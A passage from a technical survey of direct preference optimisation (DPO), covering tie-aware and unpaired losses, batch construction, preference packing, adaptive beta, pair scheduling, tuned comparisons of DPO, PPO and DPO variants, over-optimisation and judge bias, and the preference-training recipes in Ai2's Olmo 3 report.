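If raters split evenly between two responses, the best DPO margin is zero. If the dataset labels one of them the winner, DPO still trains the model to separate them. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of close pairs in machine translation by adding, for each source sentence, the two translations with the closest quality scores. The extra pairs made the DPO model's translations worse but kept the policy closer to the reference model.

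They then replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice. With reward margin $m$ and threshold $\alpha$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

For wins, the loss is the DPO loss with a fixed target margin of $\alpha$. For ties, the gradient moves the margin towards zero from either side. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1.10, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, a tie lowers the margin with a weight of 0.67, whereas DPO would treat the pair as a win and raise the margin with a weight of 0.12.

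On both translation and summarisation, adding the tied pairs did not lower quality when training used the new losses. This training performed about as well as DPO on clear preferences alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference model. The second model, due to Davidson, gave similar results.

Some feedback has no pairs at all, such as a user's thumbs-up on a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on individual responses labelled as desirable or undesirable. Let $r$ be the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for a response. The losses are

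$$\lambda_D \big[1 - \sigma(\beta (r - z))\big] \;\; \text{if desirable}, \qquad \lambda_U \big[1 - \sigma(\beta (z - r))\big] \;\; \text{if undesirable}$$

KTO computes the baseline $z$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference, by pairing prompts in the batch with responses to other prompts. The two coefficients let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind. The gradient is largest when $r$ is close to $z$ and shrinks as $r$ moves away in either direction, so a badly mislabelled response loses influence, whereas DPO would still give it a high weight.

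KTO seems to do worse than DPO where preference pairs are available. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) lists length-controlled win rates for four instruction-tuned settings, and KTO's are 2.3 to 14.1 points below DPO's. Such tests do not measure KTO's main advantage, which is that it can use feedback DPO cannot.

### One batch, step by step

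After choosing the pairs, a developer divides them into batches, each of which produces one update of the policy. A batch of 64 pairs goes through these steps:

1. The program joins each prompt to its two responses, which gives 128 sequences, and pads shorter ones to a common length.
2. The policy processes the chosen and rejected sequences together, usually in one forward pass. The program adds up the log probabilities of each response's tokens and ignores those of the prompt.
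3. The frozen reference model does the same, or the program looks up values stored earlier.
4. The four log probabilities for each pair give its reward margin and loss.
5. The program averages the 64 losses, computes the gradient by a backward pass through the policy, and updates the parameters.

The reference values take up only two numbers per pair. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the reference model, which runs only a forward pass, accounts for roughly a quarter of the total. This is consistent with the time SimPO saved in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Computing the values in advance saves memory even in a single one-epoch run, but saves time only if the developer reuses them in later epochs or runs. It does not work if the reference model changes during training.

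Step 5 averages over pairs, not tokens, so every pair counts equally in the loss. However, a pair with long responses contributes more tokens to the gradient, and its margin grows faster. Suppose each chosen token gains 0.01 in log probability and each rejected token loses 0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair of 500-token responses has a margin of 1.0 and a weight of 0.27, while a pair of 50-token responses has a margin of 0.1 and a weight of 0.48. Long pairs can therefore dominate early updates and then lose influence sooner.

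If 64 pairs do not fit in memory, the program can process them in smaller groups and add up the gradients. This gives the same result for DPO, because one pair's loss does not depend on the others. The result can depend on the grouping for methods that use batch statistics, such as KTO.

### Preference packing

In the standard procedure, the policy processes each prompt twice, once for each response. *Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) avoids this repetition by putting the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response into one sequence. A modified attention mask lets each response attend to the prompt and its own earlier tokens, but not to the other response. The position numbers restart after the prompt, so both responses are numbered as if they directly followed it. The log probabilities are the same as in the standard procedure.

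Packing shortens the total text but makes each sequence longer, and the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. For a prompt of length $p$ and two responses of lengths $a$ and $b$, Cho estimates the attention cost relative to the standard method as

$$\frac{(p + a + b)^2}{2\,\big(p + \max(a, b)\big)^2}$$

A prompt of 700 tokens with responses of 300 and 200 tokens gives a ratio of 0.72, so packing reduces attention computation by 28%. A prompt of 100 tokens with two responses of 1,000 tokens gives 1.82, so packing increases it. If the two responses are equally long, each must be shorter than about 71% of the prompt's length for packing to reduce attention computation. Packing therefore suits long conversations and questions about images, but not models that write long chains of reasoning.

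On three datasets, packing reduced training time by 20% to 22% and peak memory by 20% to 37%. The paper's headline figure of at least 37% less time comes from compounding the two savings, on the assumption that the freed memory is used for larger batches and that training speeds up in proportion.

Cho also trained Qwen2.5-72B across several machines. Packing alone made training 1.53 times as fast. Batch sorting, which groups pairs of similar length to reduce padding and waiting, made it 2.62 times as fast, and combining the two made it 3.22 times as fast. Sorting changes which pairs share an update, but Cho cites earlier work on long-context models in which sorting did not harm performance.

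### Setting beta from the batch

β-DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. It computes the batch's mean reward margin $\bar{m}$ using a default $\beta_0$, and compares it with a running average $m_0$ from earlier batches:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta_0 \big[ 1 + \alpha (\bar{m} - m_0) \big]$$

With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.6$, a running average of 1.0 and a batch mean of 1.5, $\beta$ rises to 0.13. This adjustment is meant to hold the policy closer to the reference model when the pairs are easy to separate, and to let it move further when they are hard to separate. The formula sets no lower limit on $\beta$, which in this example would reach zero if the batch mean fell about 1.7 below the running average, so an implementation needs a floor.

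The method also filters each batch before computing $\beta$. It samples a fixed share of the pairs, with selection weights that follow a bell curve centred on the running average margin. A pair two standard deviations away has about 14% of the weight of a pair at the average. This removes pairs that the policy has already learned and pairs whose labels it strongly contradicts. Some of those contradicted labels may be mistakes, and others may be useful corrections. Filtering adds little computation because DPO already computes the margins.

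Wu and colleagues reported that β-DPO had higher win rates than DPO for Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. β-DPO was later the strongest baseline in Rho's experiments, but it did badly in a run by Khorasani and colleagues that apparently failed.

### Training on half of each batch

SamS, the method of Huang and colleagues, trains a small network, called the scheduler, to choose pairs as the policy changes. After the policy's usual forward pass on each batch of 64 pairs, the scheduler uses the policy's internal representations of each pair to predict how useful that pair would be. Only the 32 highest-scoring pairs go through the backward pass.

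The scheduler learns from two signals. The first is how much the average loss falls from one batch to the next, which shows whether the last selection helped. The second favours pairs with a large reward margin and pairs whose chosen response has low probability under the policy. The first signal uses the loss from the next batch's forward pass, so it arrives one step late but needs no extra pass through the language model. A second network estimates the errors in the scheduler's predictions, so that training sometimes includes pairs whose value is uncertain.

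The length-controlled win rates show that the selection matters:

| Training data in each batch | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 pairs | 26.8% | 40.3% |
| Random 32 pairs | 25.2% | 37.5% |
| 32 pairs chosen by SamS | 33.6% | 42.2% |

For Mistral, the raw win rate rose even more, from 24.9% to 36.2%, so longer answers may have contributed. Peak memory was 18% lower than for DPO, but training took 2.4 hours instead of 2.3, so running the scheduler used up the time saved on the backward pass.

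SamS also reduced the harm from wrong labels. Swapping 20% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data lowered the accuracy of Pythia 2.8B on held-out pairs from about 64% to 58% when trained with standard DPO, and from 67% to 64% with SamS. Favouring large margins probably helps because a policy that has learned the general pattern gives mislabelled pairs low or negative margins.

### Batch size, learning rate, epochs and order

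For a fixed number of epochs, a larger batch means fewer updates. One pass through 61,000 pairs takes about 950 updates with batches of 64 and half as many with batches of 128. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in individual labels at each update, but the policy may move less overall unless the developer also raises the learning rate.

In the random-half baseline for SamS, training on 32 random pairs from each batch instead of all 64 lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.6 to 4.3 points across four settings. The number of updates stayed the same, so the drop could come from either noisier updates or training on half as much data.

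Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a tenth of OLMo 2's peak rate in SFT. The SimPO researchers searched rates from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ for each method, with batches of 128 and a single epoch. In their code notes, they call the learning rate the most critical setting and warn that $10^{-5}$ can produce incoherent or repetitive text. A falling loss does not show that a rate is safe, because the loss also fell in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Training for more epochs can also harm a model. In the summarisation experiment by Pipano and colleagues, four epochs of DPO left the model worse than before training.

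Selective DPO, a 2025 method, first trains models on part of the data to measure how difficult each pair is, then runs DPO on the easiest half, from easiest to hardest. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, it raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 40.3% to 41.7%, but measuring difficulty took more than twice as long as an ordinary DPO run. Adding SamS, which kept 75% of each batch, raised the win rate to 46.5%.

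These results do not separate the effect of ordering the pairs from the effect of dropping the hardest half. They also favour easy pairs, whereas selecting pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps favours hard ones, yet both approaches beat training on all the data in at least some tests. Both discard a large share of the pairs, and neither result shows what a developer should do with a hard pair whose label is known to be right.

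## Comparisons of DPO, its variants and reinforcement learning

A fair comparison of two training methods starts both from the same model, uses the same preference labels, tunes both equally and scores them with a reliable judge. Few published comparisons of DPO meet all four conditions. DPO beat PPO in the earliest experiments, but PPO did better in 2024, when researchers tuned it more carefully. Most of the reported differences among DPO and its variants shrink when every method goes through the same training stages and gets a similar hyperparameter search.

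### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their most controlled task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they did not need a judge. They trained GPT-2 Large 22 times, including runs with four values of $\beta$ for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

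That version of PPO had the same objective as DPO and better information about the reward. Its lower scores therefore suggest poor optimisation, which better tuning might fix, rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At a sampling temperature of zero, which was PPO's best setting, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. PPO was more sensitive to temperature, and at high settings it could do as badly as the base model. Both models then summarised news articles without further training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

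*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) had no working PPO baseline for dialogue. A publicly released PPO model did no better than the untuned Pythia 2.8B with any prompt tried, so the paper compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers instead. Its evidence for DPO over PPO therefore comes from two other tasks.

### PPO after better tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, showed how much PPO's results depend on its implementation. They added three techniques one at a time. Advantage normalisation rescales the estimates of how much better each response did than expected. Larger batches make each update less noisy. The last technique slowly moves the reference model towards the policy. The table shows a dialogue score from a separate reward model, and the share of programming problems from the APPS benchmark that at least one of five generated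 programs solved:

| Model | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% |

The basic version of PPO made a 34-billion-parameter code model much worse, while the full version improved it. On dialogue, the differences between the two versions hardly mattered. A researcher who checked an implementation only on dialogue could easily miss that it was badly tuned for code.

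With the full version, PPO also beat DPO on dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, a compromise between offline and fully online training. Between rounds, the latest model generates new responses, a reward model labels them, and the latest model becomes the new reference. This narrowed the gap, with PPO's answers preferred 36% of the time and iterative DPO's 28%.

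A safety experiment with Llama 2 7B shows what DPO needed to catch up. Helpfulness is relative to a released model called Beaver, so positive numbers are better:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
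| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general SFT model | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO could match PPO on safety but not on safety and helpfulness together. When both responses in a pair are safe, the preferred one is the more helpful one, so removing these pairs made the model safer but less helpful.

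The gap was widest on competitive programming. On CodeContests, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO, but only 3.2% after iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, it wrote meaningless code and solved none. The fall to zero looks more like a collapsed run than a typical result. The preference pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. The model may have been unlikely to write these programs itself, so the squeezing effect may have contributed.

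Later evidence shows that offline DPO can work on tasks where a program can check the answers. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 52,864 pairs of mathematical solutions. This raised the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 22.2% after SFT to 30.2%. They did not train a PPO model, so PPO might still have done better.

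### The same preference labels for DPO and PPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods on a wider range of skills. They started from the SFT version of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and used five preference datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. For PPO, the same pairs trained the reward model and supplied the prompts. The scores are averages over six categories of skill, covering 11 benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8:

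| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, by 0.7 points on average, a statistically significant but small difference. The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Raheja and Pochhi cite the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the data are good, but PPO's lead on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, was as large as on any other.

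The results for each skill varied a lot between datasets. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. PPO's advantages in reasoning and coding were largest on Nectar, at 5.4 and 6.6 points, but it scored 8 points lower than DPO on truthfulness there. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to work through problems step by step, which could explain the gains in reasoning.

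PPO can also use a stronger reward model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. PPO therefore scored one or two points higher than DPO, but it required training a reward model and generating text throughout training.

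### Offline and online sampling

DPO and PPO differ both in their loss functions and in where their responses come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the sampling. In the online version, a preference model trained on the stored pairs labelled the new responses.

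Researchers compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither could score higher simply by moving further from it. They judged the policies with a separate "gold" preference model. On summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data, online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. The differences in peak performance were larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two tasks. The researchers did not equalise computation, and online training uses more. However, the tuning favoured offline training, because they pooled offline results from many settings but used a single set of hyperparameters online.

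Tang and colleagues found that online training outperformed offline training even though it received no additional human information. They tested several explanations and concluded that neither wider coverage nor higher-quality responses could account for the gap on its own. The gap persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not contrast two responses. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying which of two responses was preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

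Offline training improved when the researchers generated the stored responses with a model close to the starting policy. This fits the later finding by Pan and colleagues that DPO benefits from including the model's own responses. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit of online training from a dataset generated once with the SFT model. Shi and colleagues showed that, in theory, online DPO does not always beat offline DPO.

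### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Over-optimisation means that a model keeps improving on the measure it trains on while its real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it in RLHF by using a fixed gold reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimised against the second model, and tracked the gold score.

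DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern of over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC-HF, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$ often peaked after only a quarter of an epoch.

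The researchers fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so if $a$ is three times $b$, the best divergence is about 55, and quality falls beyond it. The formula fitted twice as well as a quadratic in the divergence, but only about as well as a quadratic in $d$. The data therefore support the claim that quality peaks and then declines more strongly than the claim that it follows this particular curve.

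IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses, as expected from its finite target. Over-optimisation also depended on model size. The 1-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no deterioration.

Developers cannot detect the peak in win rate by watching the loss. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate. Falling probabilities of chosen responses were not a reliable warning either. If the SFT model learned from the chosen responses, their average log probability ratio approximates the negative of the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy, so it should fall whenever the policy moves away from the reference model. In the experiments, win rates improved as the chosen responses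 became somewhat less likely, and declined only when their probabilities fell further.

Pipano and colleagues later measured a decline over four epochs of DPO, which fits this pattern. Comparing two methods after a fixed amount of training can therefore mislead, because one may be past its peak while the other has yet to reach its own.

### Equal stages for DPO and its variants

The variants are also difficult to compare with one another because they often come with different training procedures. For example, ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, have no separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained eight methods in the same two stages, SFT and then preference training. For ORPO and ASFT, they removed the SFT term from the loss and ran SFT beforehand. They also added a coefficient $\beta$ to both, so that every method had a similar setting to tune.

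To test the effect of the stages, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | No prior SFT, SFT term in the loss | Prior SFT, SFT term in the loss | Prior SFT, no SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8% | 13.4% | 24.1% |
| ASFT | 14.5% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| DPO | – | – | 23.4% |

In its original form, ORPO seems much worse than DPO. When the stages are separated, the two perform equally well, within the margin of error. Tuning $\beta$ added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the main experiments with the same model.

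With a separate SFT stage on only 10% of UltraChat, about 21,000 conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved after SFT on the full dataset.

### Equal tuning and the differences that remained

The main comparison covered Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The paper's experiments used about 651 GPU-days in total. The plan was to try at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each method. In practice, the number of combinations tried on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 7 for SimPO to 36 for a method called NCA, with 18 for DPO. These differences do not explain the main result, because the methods that lost were tried with more combinations than most of those that won.

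What separated them was whether the loss compares the two responses or scores each one on its own. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, because their losses depend only on the difference between the two scores. NCA, Cal-DPO, ASFT and APO-Zero (which is unrelated to the APO method for code) are pointwise, and push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately. If $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores, including the factor $\beta$, the simplest versions are

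$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(r_w) - \log \sigma(-r_l)$$

In the worked pair, the chosen and rejected responses score 0.2 and −0.8 if the chosen response becomes more likely, and −0.5 and −1.5 if both become less likely. The pairwise loss is 0.31 in both cases, while the pointwise loss is 0.97 in the first and 1.18 in the second. A pointwise loss therefore discourages likelihood displacement, which might seem an advantage.

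The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B and average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models:

| Method | Type | Arena-Hard | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6% | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
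| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

On Arena-Hard and the 14B mathematics test, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, the chance of all four pairwise methods ranking above all four pointwise ones on a given test would be 1 in 70. Mistral 7B showed the same separation on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For the 8-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2, the average of each pairwise method's three best configurations exceeded that of every pointwise method, so the evidence does not depend on one lucky setting.

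Differences within the pairwise group were small and inconsistent. SimPO had the highest score on Arena-Hard and the lowest of the four in mathematics. The paper's claim that no method does better than DPO after tuning is slightly too strong, since SimPO and ORPO scored about 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. However, each of those scores has a 95% interval of about ±2 points.

The methods were also hard to rank on summarisation because the task was too easy. With seven of the eight methods, Llama 3.2 3B won over 90% of its comparisons.

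### Why pairwise losses may do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to biases that depend on the prompt rather than on either response. For example, a model may give high scores to both answers to one prompt and low scores to both answers to another. This shift doesn't affect a pairwise loss, but a pointwise loss keeps pushing the two scores to opposite sides of zero, even when the pair is already in the right order. They argue that this takes up capacity the model could use for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

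Their explanation predicts a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both jobs on easy tasks and too little for either on very hard ones. They tested the explanation with networks of one to eight hidden units, adding the same bonus to both responses for half of the prompts, and report that the results support it.

The idea is plausible but hard to refute, because a task's difficulty is judged partly from the results. If two types of loss perform equally well, the task can be called either too easy or too hard. A stronger test would be to measure difficulty beforehand and predict on which tasks the two losses should perform differently.

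The choice of score matters as well as the type of loss. The researchers repeated the mathematics experiment with a score based on a different divergence, the forward KL. The pairwise version again beat the pointwise one, by 28.4% to 27.5% on the 14B model. But both were below all four pointwise methods in the table, so a poor choice of score can hurt performance more than a poor choice of loss type.

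### Apparent gains from length and from the judge

A method can score higher on a benchmark by teaching a model to write longer answers. In the 2024 experiments on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well response length predicts implicit reward. Length explained more of the reward in the smallest model than in larger ones, and more when the policy stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model relies on the simplest features of the data when it has little capacity or is constrained to stay close to the reference. Experiments on small models, which are common in this literature, may therefore partly measure how quickly each method teaches a model to write longer answers.

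Penalising length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence in these experiments, but the model still over-optimised, perhaps even more than without the penalty. The policy can exploit other weaknesses in the data when length is no longer rewarded.

The wording of the judge's instructions can change which method wins. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries with those of PPO at its best temperature, and gave GPT-4 the same comparisons with two different prompts. One asked only which summary better covered the important points, while the other also asked which was more concise:

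| Judge | DPO's win rate over PPO | SFT model's win rate over PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions concision | 54% | 32% |
| People | 58% | 43% |

DPO would have lost with the simple prompt. The researchers found that GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given this prompt, so they used the other prompt for their main results. Even with that prompt, GPT-4 rated the SFT model 11 points lower than people did. Studies that report only an automated win rate may therefore overstate the benefit of preference training over SFT.

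GPT-4's individual judgements were about as reliable as human ones. With the prompt that mentions concision, it agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, and people agreed with each other on 65%. But this agreement does not rule out a consistent bias towards one method, which averaging over more prompts cannot remove.

The choice of benchmark has a similar effect. In tests by Ivison and colleagues, PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 overall. When they continued training with PPO, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Judged by AlpacaEval alone, the extra training would have looked like an improvement.

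### Apparent gains from unequal tuning

A poorly tuned DPO baseline can create a larger performance gap than most new methods claim. Researchers often run DPO with its original default, $\beta = 0.1$. In the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best value on UltraFeedback was 0.01 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.005 for Mistral 7B and 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B, although 0.1 was best for mathematics with the 7B model. Tuning a new method while leaving DPO at its default therefore favours the new method.

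Trying more settings also raises the best score by chance. Suppose every setting is equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 7 settings will score about 2.0 points above the true level on average, and the best of 36 about 3.2. The method with 36 settings then appears 1.2 points better, which is as large as many of the gains that papers on DPO variants report. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would avoid this.

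Tables that collect scores from different papers have all these problems. Raheja and Pochhi list length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B of 31.5% for SimPO, 28.4% for PPO and 25.1% for DPO, without giving the source or training setup of each score. They recommend SimPO as the default for most developers, but in the matched mathematics tests, which used no judge, DPO scored 1.3 points higher than SimPO at both model sizes.

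## What developers of released models report

Developers' technical reports show how preference training works at full scale. Scores for each training stage can show that a recipe worked, but seldom that another would have done worse, because developers rarely train a large model with two complete recipes. Most closed developers do not publish their preference data or settings. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the strongest models with downloadable weights usually come without their data and recipes. The detailed evidence therefore comes from a few fully open projects.

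### Adoption in 2023 and 2024

DPO took some months to catch on. When it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF, and most openly released assistants had gone through SFT only. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that researchers needed until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked. He explains in the RLHF Book that the learning rate had to be surprisingly low. Wider adoption began with Zephyr-β that October, and Tülu 2 was another early example. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron-4 340B and Tülu 3 later used DPO or a variant of it.

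The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3, released in November 2024, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check the model's answers. The preference pairs included some responses from the model being trained and a larger number from other models.

The best learning rate for DPO depends on the model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than Ai2 had used in its earlier recipe for Llama 3.1. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ai2 tried five DPO rates between $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$. The best was $2 \times 10^{-6}$, half the best rate for SFT.

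### Olmo 3: DPO before reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (Ai2, 2025) contains one of the fullest accounts of an offline stage. The Olmo 3 family includes Think models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Both are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

Ai2 used a length-normalised DPO loss with $\beta = 5$, which looks very large beside the usual 0.1. But for two responses of 500 tokens, the loss is the same as that of standard DPO with $\beta = 0.01$. All three runs in the table used batches of 128 pairs and a single epoch:

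| | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Learning rate, SFT | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, merged | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Learning rate, DPO | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

The 7B Think model's learning rate was about 600 times lower in DPO than in SFT. The Instruct model's DPO learning rate was the same as the one Rafailov and colleagues used in 2023.

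The next table gives scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. AIME is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Benchmark | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
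| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

DPO improved mathematics in all four models and programming in three. It did little to improve precise instruction-following and slightly worsened it in the Think models, but reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss. The gains from DPO may be slightly overstated, because Ai2 tried several learning rates and dataset sizes and chose among the results using its own evaluation suite.

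Two smaller experiments tested whether the DPO stage was necessary. In the first, Ai2 took a 7B Think model after SFT, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, and continued SFT on the chosen responses alone. The average fell to 64.5. Applying DPO to the original SFT model instead, with the same chosen responses paired with much worse ones, raised the average to 72.9. The developers suspect that the model had already learned from better examples than the chosen responses. A badly chosen learning rate for the extra SFT could also have lowered the scores.

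The second experiment tested DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning:

| Training of the 7B Think model | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

Ai2 says reinforcement learning improves the model more after DPO than directly after SFT, but in these averages it added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT. DPO raised the model's score before reinforcement learning, and most of that advantage remained afterwards. The scores come from single evaluation runs, and reinforcement learning stopped after 1,000 steps, so a longer run might have closed the gap.

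### How Ai2 built the pairs

The preference data for the Think models applied delta learning, with Qwen3 32B writing every chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B writing every rejected one. The Instruct data combined 125,000 pairs of this kind, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and about 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

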